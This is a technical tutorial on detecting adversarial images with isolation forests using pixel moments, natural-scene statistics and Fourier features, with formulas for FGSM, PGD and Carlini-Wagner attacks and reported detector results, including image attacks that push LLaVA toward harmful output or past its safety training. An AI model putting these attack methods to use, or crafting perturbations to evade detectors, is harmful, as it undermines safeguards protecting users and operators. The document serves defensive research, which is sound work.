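# Detecting adversarial images with isolation forests and simple image statistics

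## Adversarial images and what an input detector has to do

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. The perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original, is often too faint for a person to notice. The target model, the one under attack, may be a classifier, which assigns each image one label from a fixed list, or a vision-language model, which takes an image together with text. An input detector is a separate program that examines each incoming image and decides whether to pass it to the target model. One kind that needs little computation calculates a few statistics of the image and passes them to an isolation forest, an ensemble of random trees that scores a point as unusual when it takes few random splits to separate it from the other points.

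Undefended classifiers fail badly under attack. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 74.5% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 3.5% under the simplest standard attack and to 0.2% under a stronger attack with the same limit on pixel changes.

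Results for vision-language models vary more with the task. CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it to short text descriptions, fails under even smaller changes. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) compiles a comparison in which CLIP's accuracy on a set of pet photographs drops from 87.4% to 1.0%. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports an attack on LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, whose accuracy on 500 questions fell only from 87.4% to 79.0%. That attack aimed only to make the answers worse. The same paper describes an earlier study, *Image Hijacks*, in which the attacker sought a particular output, and altered images made a LLaVA model produce exact strings or harmful text more than 80% of the time.

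### How a small change moves the output

The usual explanation starts from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an attacker can shift every pixel slightly in the direction of its weight's sign. If there are $n$ pixels, the weights have average magnitude $m$, and each pixel moves by $\epsilon$, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the change to each pixel is tiny.

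A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If every weight has size 0.01, moving each value by 0.031 in the right direction shifts the output by about 47. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the output by about 0.12. A perturbation this small therefore has a large effect only when someone has aligned it with the model.

It is less clear whether this explains deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that clean images and their attacked versions do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network is more nonlinear in the attack direction than in a random one. However, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the score of the attacker's chosen label changes almost linearly along the line from a clean image to its adversarial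 counterpart. Building a detector doesn't require settling this, because either way an attack can spread a very small change over very many pixels, and any image statistic has to distinguish that change from the ordinary variation between photographs.

### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker allows. An ordinary image file stores each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, where one brightness level is 1/255, or about 0.004. A budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$ (about 0.031) therefore lets the attacker change each channel by up to eight levels. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because values can't go below 0.

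Papers use different scales for the perturbation size $\epsilon$. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measure it in pixel levels from 0 to 255, so their $\epsilon = 8$ is 8/255 in papers that scale pixel values to between 0 and 1. They kept most of their experiments to 16 levels or fewer because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

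A per-pixel limit like this is an $L_\infty$ budget, which caps the largest change to any one value but not how many values change. Two other common measures are $L_0$, which counts the altered pixels, and $L_2$, the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The measures aren't interchangeable. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the standard $L_2$ budget of 0.5 for these images.

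### Four standard attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the model's loss. The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how far the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ on image $x$ is from the correct label $y$. Its gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x J$, gives the direction in which to change each pixel value slightly to raise the loss, and how fast the loss would rise.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

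$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The attack moves every value with a nonzero gradient up or down by the full budget. It takes one gradient computation, but it is crude because the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide eight levels away.

Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step in small increments. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at $x_0 = x$ and computes

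$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping keeps every value within $\epsilon$ of the original and inside the valid range. They set $\alpha$ to one brightness level and used $\min(\epsilon + 4,\ 1.25\epsilon)$ steps, which is ten steps when $\epsilon$ is eight levels.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) has nearly the same update:

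$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ returns the image to the allowed region, which for an $L_\infty$ budget means clipping. The practical difference is that PGD starts from a random point inside the budget instead of the original image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became the default test.

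The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem around. FGSM, BIM and PGD fix a budget and do as much damage as they can within it, whereas Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The perturbation is $\delta$, and $f$ measures how far the model still is from outputting the attacker's chosen label $t$. In their $L_2$ version (which squares the length term)

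$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the model's raw score for label $i$. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between a small change and a successful one, and the attack finds it by repeated search. With $\kappa = 0$ the optimiser stops pushing as soon as label $t$ draws level with its nearest rival. A larger $\kappa$ demands a clear lead, usually at the price of a larger perturbation. This attack is slow (up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value of $c$ in their comparison of loss functions) and the changes can be minute. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a large photograph classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

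### Why detect attacks instead of resisting them

The obvious alternative to detection is a target model that labels attacked images correctly. The main way to get one is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked images during training and teach the model their correct labels. This method is partly effective. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 and 87.3% on clean images. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training.

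Robust models have improved, but they are still less accurate than ordinary models on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 scores 93.6% on clean images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, and 75.28% under a strong standard set of attacks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the most robust model at 4/255 scores 78.8% on clean images, 12.2 points below the best ordinary model, and 62.12% under attack. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is possible today.

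Adversarial training also takes about nine times the usual computation, according to Stalder and colleagues, who note that the resulting robustness depends on the attacks developers used in training. It can also make CLIP much less accurate on clean images. In Fu and Zhang's comparison, one adversarial fine-tuning method raises CLIP's accuracy on attacked pet photographs from 1.0% to 38.4% but lowers its accuracy on clean ones from 87.4% to 62.1%.

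A detector doesn't change the target model, so an operator can put one in front of a model that somebody else trained, and can replace the detector without retraining the model. But a detector may wrongly reject clean images. A 5% rejection rate on these images is roughly equal to the loss in clean accuracy from using the best robust CIFAR-10 model. A detector also can't recover the correct answer for an attacked image, only flag the attack.

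### From image to action

The pipeline has five stages:

1. An image arrives.
2. The detector computes a feature vector, the short list of statistics that stands in for the image from here on.
3. The isolation forest turns the feature vector into an anomaly score between 0 and 1. Higher means more unusual.
4. The detector compares the score with a threshold that the operator chose beforehand.
5. Below the threshold, the image goes to the target model. Above it, the system takes some action, such as refusing the image, sending it to a person or logging it.

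Stage 2 discards most of the information. It may reduce a photograph with 150,528 values to a dozen numbers, and the forest cannot use anything those numbers leave out.

In *Nowhere to Hide*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built a detector with this structure and only two features. They trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, on clean images. One feature is the reconstruction error, which they expect to be large for heavily perturbed images. The other is how much the target model's output changes between the image and its reconstruction, which should catch faint perturbations that the reconstruction filters out. An isolation forest fitted on the features of clean images then flags outliers. Pixel moments, Fourier magnitudes and gradient magnitudes are even simpler features because they require neither an autoencoder nor access to the target model.

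### Fitting on clean images or on attacks

A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of clean and attacked images. It can pick out the features that separate the two, which helps when the attacks it faces resemble those in its training set. But the builder has to generate the training attacks and choose their types and budgets. Liu and colleagues expect the accuracy of such detectors to fall when new attacks appear. Something similar happened in adversarial training, where Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against large FGSM perturbations overfitted to them and were not robust to PGD.

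A detector fitted only on clean images needs no attack examples. It does need a sample of clean images that resembles what the system will receive, and it assumes that attacked images look unusual in the chosen features. But a clean image, such as a scanned document or a night-time photograph, may also look unusual, and a weakly attacked image may not. Liu and colleagues cite MagNet, an earlier detector that also learns from clean images, whose detection rate for FGSM images fell from 100% at $\epsilon = 32$ to 3% at the weaker setting of $\epsilon = 16$.

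A detector whose forest is fitted only on clean images still uses attack examples if its builder chooses the features or the threshold by checking which ones catch PGD. Its results on PGD will then overstate its performance.

### What the attacker knows

Security researchers usually sort attackers by their access to the target model. In a white-box attack the attacker has its parameters and gradients, in a black-box attack none of its internals, and grey-box covers the cases between. A detector adds another thing to know about, and an attacker with complete access to the target model may have no idea that a detector exists. So it makes sense to describe knowledge of the detector separately, at three levels:

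- An unaware attacker attacks the target model without knowing that there is a detector. Running off-the-shelf FGSM or PGD and then scoring the images tests this case only.
- An attacker able to query can submit images and observe the response, but has no view of the detector's internals. A system that returns the anomaly score gives away more than one that merely refuses.
- An attacker with full knowledge has the features, the fitted forest and the threshold.

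An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the perturbation to both evade it and fool the target model. Attackers at the last two levels can do this.

Mądry and colleagues' results for the target model show how much an attacker's knowledge matters. They ran seven-step PGD at 8/255 against the same robust network three times, changing only the source of the gradients. The network's accuracy was 86.0% with gradients from an ordinarily trained copy, 64.2% with gradients from a separately trained robust copy, and 50.0% with its own gradients. Carlini and Wagner assume full access to the model and call this conservative but realistic, since an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute and attack that. They also showed that testing a defense only against existing attacks can be misleading. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of earlier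 attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their new attacks succeeded on 100% of images.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector examines 100 attacked images and 1,000 clean ones, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged images that were attacked, here 80 of 130, or about 62%.

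Precision depends on the mix of images as well as on the detector. With 100,000 clean images and the same two rates, the detector would raise 5,000 false alarms and precision would fall to 1.6%. High precision on a test set that is half attacks is therefore weak evidence of high precision in a service where attacks are rare.

Test results also depend on which images count as attacked. Kurakin and colleagues call every image their methods generate adversarial, whether or not the classifier gets it wrong. If a test does the same, its true-positive rate includes detections of attacks that had already failed. The rate among successful attacks matters more for protection, and it can be quite different.

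Unlike these measures, AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots true-positive rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three attacked images score 0.48, 0.55 and 0.70, and four clean ones score 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.62. The attacked image scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. But to avoid any false alarms on these images, an operator must set the threshold above 0.62, and the detector then catches only one of the three attacks.

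## Pixel moments and natural-image statistics

The simplest feature vector describes the histogram of pixel values: how many pixels have each brightness, regardless of where they are. Four numbers, known as moments, summarise its shape. For pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ they are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2$$

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3 \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

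The mean $\mu$ is the average brightness. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures spread, and its square root, the standard deviation $\sigma$, is a common measure of contrast. Skewness $\gamma$ is positive when a few pixels are much brighter than the rest and negative when a few are much darker. Excess kurtosis $\kappa$ measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values, and the 3 subtracted in its definition makes it zero for a normal distribution. For example, four pixels at 0.2 and one at 0.7 have mean 0.3, standard deviation 0.2, skewness 1.5 and excess kurtosis 0.25.

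Moments take almost no computation, and they are also used in detectors built for other purposes. *SPECTRA-Net* (2026), designed to recognise AI-generated images, computes eight: the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel, plus the skewness and kurtosis of the whole image. But moments are very weak signals for detecting adversarial images.

### A toy model

Suppose a row of pixels has a standard deviation of 0.25, and each pixel has a correlation of 0.95 with its neighbour. An attacker adds either +8/255 or −8/255 to every pixel. Real attackers take the signs from the model's gradient, but here each sign is an independent coin flip. Variances of independent quantities add, so

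$$\mathrm{Var}(x+\delta) = \sigma^2 + \epsilon^2 = 0.0625 + 0.00098$$

The variance rises by $\epsilon^2/\sigma^2$, or about 1.6%. The standard deviation rises by 0.8%, from 0.250 to 0.252, a difference of half a brightness level.

The other moments are no more useful for detection. In a colour image with 150,528 values, the perturbation's random signs nearly cancel, so the mean typically moves by 0.02 of a brightness level. Skewness shrinks towards zero by about 2.3% and excess kurtosis by about 3%, because the perturbation increases the variance in their denominators but adds almost nothing to their numerators.

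Contrast varies between ordinary photographs by far more than 0.8%. *Low-Level Contrast Statistics of Natural Images* (Ghodrati, Ghodousi and Yoonessi, 2016) measured the contrast of 1,000 greyscale photographs of animals, landscapes and streets as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The average was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between photographs and a range from 0.12 to 1.62. A 0.8% rise takes the average photograph from 0.520 to 0.524, which is about one fortieth of the standard deviation between photographs. If contrast follows a normal distribution, a detector that uses it alone has an AUC of about 0.507, and flags about 5.2% of attacked images when its threshold is set to flag 5% of clean ones.

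Mean brightness varies widely too. For the 240 photographs of people handling objects in *You won’t believe what this guy is doing with the potato*, it averages about 146 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of about 34 levels. Even an attacker who moved every pixel eight levels in the same direction would shift an image's mean by only about a quarter of that standard deviation. In *Adaptation to Changes in Higher-Order Stimulus Statistics in the Salamander Retina*, Tkačik, Ghosh and colleagues (2014) measured the higher moments of 501 natural images, after averaging the light over small patches, and designed artificial stimuli to cover the range they found. The stimuli ran from −1.9 to 1.9 in skewness and from −1.8 to about 6 in excess kurtosis, so a 3% change in either is tiny by comparison.

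The same perturbation raises the standard deviation of a low-contrast image by a larger proportion, because $\epsilon^2/\sigma^2$ grows as $\sigma$ falls, but it also brings the image's contrast closer to that of the average photograph. In a photograph with mean 0.5 and a contrast of 0.12, the lowest that Ghodrati and colleagues found, the standard deviation rises by 13%, but the contrast only rises to about 0.135. An isolation forest would therefore tend to score the attacked image as slightly less unusual than the clean one.

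Even the small rise in variance depends on the perturbation being unrelated to the image. A correlation of −0.06 between the two cancels it.

Moments do so badly because they ignore position. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves every moment unchanged, and the calculation above did not use the neighbour correlation of 0.95. Statistics that compare nearby pixels respond much more strongly. In the same toy row, the variance of the differences between neighbours rises by about 31%, and the power at the highest spatial frequency rises by about 61%.

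### Normalising each neighbourhood

Natural scene statistics are a stronger version of the same idea. They first remove the local brightness and contrast, which vary most from one photograph to the next, and then describe the histogram of what is left. The usual method computes mean-subtracted contrast-normalised (MSCN) coefficients. For a pixel of brightness $I(i,j)$,

$$\hat{I}(i,j) = \frac{I(i,j) - \mu(i,j)}{\sigma(i,j) + c}$$

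Here $\mu(i,j)$ and $\sigma(i,j)$ are the mean and standard deviation of a 7-by-7 neighbourhood around the pixel:

$$\mu(i,j) = \sum_{p,q} w_{p,q}\, I(i+p,\,j+q)$$

$$\sigma(i,j)^2 = \sum_{p,q} w_{p,q}\, I(i+p,\,j+q)^2 \;-\; \mu(i,j)^2$$

The offsets $p$ and $q$ run from −3 to 3. The weights $w_{p,q}$ add up to 1 and follow a Gaussian, so nearer pixels count more. The small constant $c$ prevents division by zero.

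The raw histogram of a photograph mixes many regions, such as a bright smooth sky, a dark hedge and a mid-grey wall, each with its own average and spread, so the histogram's shape depends on what the photograph shows. Subtracting the local mean centres every region on zero, and dividing by the local standard deviation gives them all roughly the same spread. The pooled histogram is then similar for very different scenes. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Banding Artifacts on Compressed Videos* (2025) states that the coefficients of high-quality natural images tend strongly towards a Gaussian distribution, and that distortions disturb this in predictable ways.

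The toy row shows why it helps to measure variance locally. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the variance inside a seven-pixel window is only about 11% of the whole row's. The perturbation changes independently from pixel to pixel, so it keeps six sevenths of its variance inside the same window. It therefore raises local variance by about 12.6%, eight times the rise across the whole row.

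Dividing by the local standard deviation then removes most of that rise, because it rescales every neighbourhood. Evidence remains in the shape of the histogram and in how neighbouring coefficients relate. In a patch of sky with a local standard deviation of 2 brightness levels, and with $c$ set to 1 level, a pixel exactly at the local mean has a coefficient of 0. After independent changes of ±8 levels, the local standard deviation is about 8.2 and the same pixel has a coefficient of about +0.87 or −0.87. Across the patch, the coefficients now cluster around two values instead of forming a single hump. Their signs also vary at random from one pixel to the next, whereas a smooth gradient in the sky would have given neighbours the same sign.

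### Eighteen numbers per image

To turn the histogram into features, a program fits a generalised Gaussian distribution to it:

$$f(x;\beta,\sigma^2) = \frac{\beta}{2\alpha\,\Gamma(1/\beta)}\exp\left(-\left(\frac{|x|}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta}\right) \qquad \alpha = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma(1/\beta)}{\Gamma(3/\beta)}}$$

$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The curve is Gaussian when the shape parameter $\beta$ is 2, has a sharp peak and heavy tails when $\beta = 1$, and approaches a uniform distribution as $\beta$ grows. The fit gives two features, $\beta$ and $\sigma^2$.

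Sixteen more come from neighbours. The program multiplies each coefficient by the next one horizontally, vertically and along the two diagonals, which gives four new histograms. These are lopsided, so it fits each with a generalised Gaussian whose left and right sides have separate widths:

$$f(x;\nu,\sigma_l^2,\sigma_r^2) = \frac{\nu}{(\alpha_l+\alpha_r)\,\Gamma(1/\nu)}\exp\left(-\left(\frac{|x|}{\alpha_s}\right)^{\nu}\right)$$

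where $\alpha_s$ is $\alpha_l$ for negative $x$ and $\alpha_r$ otherwise, and each is computed from its own $\sigma$ as before, with $\nu$ in place of $\beta$. Each fit gives a shape $\nu$, two variances and a mean $\eta = (\alpha_r-\alpha_l)\,\Gamma(2/\nu)/\Gamma(1/\nu)$.

Engineers developed these features to measure image quality. BRISQUE, a widely used quality score, feeds them to a model trained on human ratings. Because the features respond to quality, a heavily compressed photo can look abnormal and cause a false alarm even if no one has attacked it. *Learning QoE from Packet-Level Measurements in Encrypted Video Conferencing Traffic* (2026) lists blur, JPEG compression and transmission faults among the distortions that shift the statistics.

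### The 2021 detector

Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, used the 18 features in a supervised attack detector. The detector is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between two labelled groups. They trained one SVM for each dataset, using 1,000 clean images and 1,000 PGD images. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

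They tested it on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, keeping only attacks that had fooled the classifier. It detected every FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner image except 2% of the Carlini-Wagner images on Tiny-ImageNet. False-positive rates were 1.9% on MNIST, 2.0% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

These results are excellent, but the attacks were fairly conspicuous. The budget for FGSM and PGD was 0.3 on MNIST, about 77 brightness levels, and 0.03 on the colour datasets. The Carlini-Wagner attacks used a confidence parameter $\kappa$ of 20 and 50 instead of 0, which favours larger perturbations. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the method detects the faintest perturbations.

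*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) retested eight detectors under the same conditions, including one based on natural-scene statistics that two of the team, Hamidouche and Fezza, had helped build. On CIFAR-10, that detector flagged 6.6% of clean images. It caught 87.6% of FGSM images at 8/255 but only 57.1% of PGD images with the same budget. Against PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.25, it caught 7.4%, barely more than its false-positive rate, although that attack had cut the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 14%.

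Results on Tiny-ImageNet were worse. The detector flagged 21.4% of PGD images with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 and 21.8% of clean images. Aldahdooh and colleagues attributed the false positives to the many noisy images in the training data.

Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, trained the same kind of detector on PGD images at 8/255 and then varied the size of the attack. Their CIFAR-10 results for $L_2$ PGD with the usual loss show a steady climb. The second column converts each budget into a typical (root-mean-square) change per value:

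| $L_2$ budget | Typical change, in brightness levels | Attacks that fool the classifier | AUC | Clean images flagged when 95% of attacks are caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.6 | 39% | 0.495 | 93.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 78% | 0.559 | 89.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 93% | 0.683 | 77.4% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 94% | 0.844 | 50.6% |
| 2 | 9.2 | 94% | 0.968 | 13.9% |

The detector is still poor at a budget of 0.5 and becomes useful only at larger budgets, which give the attacker almost no further benefit. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which look for the smallest sufficient change, are also hard to detect, with AUCs of 0.564 and 0.570 respectively. The toy model suggests why, since the added variance grows with the square of the perturbation size. At a typical change of 1.2 levels, the 12.6% rise in local variance shrinks to about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues had also judged that detectors based on sample statistics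 were unlikely to catch slight perturbations.

The results at 8/255 are harder to explain. The original paper reports near-perfect detection of PGD on CIFAR-10, while Aldahdooh and colleagues report 57%. One likely factor is that Aldahdooh and colleagues trained the SVM on a mixture of budgets from 8/255 up to 0.5, so large perturbations may have had the most influence on its decision boundary. But this can't fully explain the gap, because Granese and colleagues trained at 8/255 only and got an AUC of 0.885 on FGSM, BIM and PGD at that size, against more than 0.997 in the original paper. Their scoring was stricter, because an image counted as detected only if the detector caught every successful attack on it. The target classifiers also differed.

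Larger perturbations aren't always easier to detect, either. When Granese and colleagues added Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, to the other three attacks at a budget of 0.125, the AUC fell to 0.094. An AUC so far below 0.5 means that the features changed in a direction the SVM had learned to associate with clean images. An isolation forest might do better, because it can flag unusual values in either direction. On faint PGD perturbations, it would probably do worse than the SVM, which had learned from examples which of the 18 features to use.

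The latest direct comparison appears to be *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024), which chose this detector as its main comparison because it had the best overall scores among published methods against several attacks at once. Those scores were still modest, with an average AUC against simultaneous attacks of 0.907 on MNIST and 0.718 on CIFAR-10 in Granese and colleagues' tests.

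Newer work on simple image statistics uses other features. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a supervised detector that takes 51 numbers per image. These come mostly from gradients and the Fourier spectrum, and none are raw pixel moments or MSCN coefficients. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) uses a single number, the energy of the image's gradients divided by the energy of its pixels.

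## Fourier magnitudes

Moments ignore position, so they can't distinguish a smooth ramp from a checkerboard made of the same pixel values. The Fourier transform can, because it expresses an image as a sum of waves that differ in direction and frequency (the number of cycles that fit across the image) and gives the strength of each. A perturbation that varies from one pixel to the next strengthens the highest-frequency waves, which are weak in most photographs.

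The pixel rows [0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4] and [0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4] have the same histogram, and therefore the same moments, but different Fourier magnitudes. The fastest wave that four pixels can represent alternates between +1 and −1. Multiplying each row by this wave pixel by pixel and summing the products gives 0 for the first row and −0.4 for the second, so the magnitudes are 0 and 0.4. For the wave that completes one cycle in four pixels, the magnitudes are 0.28 for the first row and 0 for the second.

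### The transform and its magnitude

For one colour channel $I$ with width $W$ and height $H$, the two-dimensional transform is

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{x=0}^{W-1}\sum_{y=0}^{H-1} I(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{ux}{W}+\frac{vy}{H}\right)}$$

where $u$ and $v$ count the cycles across and down the image. Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude is the strength of the wave:

$$|F(u,v)| = \sqrt{\mathrm{Re}(F(u,v))^2 + \mathrm{Im}(F(u,v))^2}$$

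The angle of a Fourier coefficient, called the phase, determines where the wave's crests fall. The squared magnitude is the wave's power, or energy. The coefficient $F(0,0)$ is the sum of all pixel values. It is usually far larger than the other coefficients, so it is best left out when comparing frequencies.

Shifting an image sideways, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other, changes the phases of its Fourier coefficients but not their magnitudes. The magnitudes therefore describe the kind of texture in an image, regardless of where that texture appears.

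### Why noise stands out at high frequencies

In the toy row from the previous section, pixels that are $k$ places apart have covariance $\sigma^2\rho^k$, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\rho = 0.95$. The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of these covariances, and summing the two geometric series gives

$$S(\omega) = \sigma^2\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho^{|k|}e^{-i\omega k} = \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{1-2\rho\cos\omega+\rho^2}$$

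The frequency $\omega$ runs from 0, for the slowest variation, to $\pi$, for values that alternate from pixel to pixel. At the two ends the formula simplifies to

$$S(0) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho} = 0.0625 \times 39 \approx 2.44 \qquad S(\pi) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho} = \frac{0.0625}{39} \approx 0.0016$$

The perturbation adds +8/255 or −8/255 to each pixel independently. Its covariance is $\epsilon^2$ at distance zero and zero at every other distance, so only one term of the sum is nonzero and the perturbation's spectrum is flat at $\epsilon^2 \approx 0.00098$.

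| Frequency | Power of the clean row | Power added | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.44 | 0.00098 | 0.04% |
| $\pi/4$ | 0.0109 | 0.00098 | 9% |
| $\pi/2$ | 0.0032 | 0.00098 | 31% |
| $\pi$ | 0.0016 | 0.00098 | 61% |

Real photographs have similar spectra because brightness changes gradually across most surfaces, while edges and fine texture take up fewer pixels. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes their Fourier magnitudes as following a power law, with larger magnitudes at low frequencies, so it measures attacks by the percentage change at each frequency.

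A 61% rise is far larger than the 0.8% rise in standard deviation, but its usefulness for detection depends on how much clean photographs differ from one another. A clean row with a little more texture, where the correlation between neighbours is 0.92 instead of 0.95, has 62% more power at the highest frequency. A detector that used only this measurement would confuse such a row with an adversarial one.

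The shape of the spectrum is more useful. Extra texture also raises the power at $\pi/2$ by 62%, while the attack raises it by only 31%. The power at $\pi$ is almost exactly half the power at $\pi/2$ in both clean rows, but 62% of it in the attacked row. But camera noise is also roughly independent from pixel to pixel, so a grainy night photograph may show the same change in shape.

### Reducing the spectrum to features

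A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 Fourier magnitudes, and a builder can condense them in several ways.

Band shares are the fractions of the total energy in the low, middle and high frequency bands. With three equally wide bands, the attack on the toy row raises the high band's share from 0.94% to 1.44% and the middle band's from 1.88% to 2.37%, and lowers the low band's from 97.2% to 96.2%.

The **radial profile** is the average power over each ring of equal frequency, $r = \sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, divided by the total power. The averaging merges all directions. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) computes this profile for perturbations of 224-by-224 images, then groups the frequencies into bands that double in width, up to 56–112 cycles per image. The top band contains about three quarters of the coefficients up to 112 cycles, so most of the energy of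 independent noise falls there. A detector has to compute the profile of the whole incoming image because it does not receive the perturbation separately.

**Spectral entropy.** Divide each magnitude by the sum of all magnitudes to get shares $q(u,v)$, and compute

$$H = -\sum_{u,v} q(u,v)\log q(u,v)$$

The entropy is low when a few waves dominate and high when the spectrum is even. Four waves with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17 (using natural logarithms). Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94, and equal shares give the maximum, 1.39.

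Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, tested two such features without training a classifier on them. One was the energy outside a circle of radius 8 around zero frequency divided by the energy inside it, and the other was spectral entropy. The attacked images targeted LLaVA with either hidden instructions or perturbations meant to bypass its safety training. The energy ratio had an AUC of 0.67 on hidden instructions and 0.65 on the safety attacks. Entropy had AUCs of 0.83 and 0.84, and the average of the two features reached 0.87 on both. The hidden-instruction test had only 25 clean images, so its false-positive rate is very uncertain.

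Yang and colleagues use nine frequency features in their supervised detector, including spectral entropy and the shares of three frequency bands. Entropy and the middle band's share were among the features that contributed most to the detector's decisions. Yang and colleagues expect attacks to amplify high frequencies, whereas Zhong and colleagues expect attacks to weaken them. An isolation forest can flag either change, so its builder doesn't have to predict which will occur.

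### SpectralDefense

In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) skipped the condensing step and gave all 3,072 magnitudes to a classifier. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network, kept only the images it labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and paired each with its clean original, which gave them about 8,000 pairs. For each attack, they trained a separate logistic regression, which learns one weight per magnitude, on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

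At a budget of 0.03, the AUC was 0.997 for FGSM, 0.978 for BIM and 0.979 for PGD. A detector trained on one of these attacks also worked on the other two, with AUCs of at least 0.973. But the AUC was only 0.609 for DeepFool and 0.561 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, even when the detector was trained on the same attack. A detector that used phases instead of magnitudes scored close to chance on all five attacks, between 50.5% and 52.8%.

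On FGSM images, logistic regression was 98.1% accurate, while a nearest-neighbours classifier, which compares each image with the most similar training images, was 72.5% accurate with the same magnitudes. This is probably because nearest neighbours can't learn which magnitudes to ignore. An isolation forest fitted on clean images can't learn that either, which is a good reason to condense the spectrum before fitting one.

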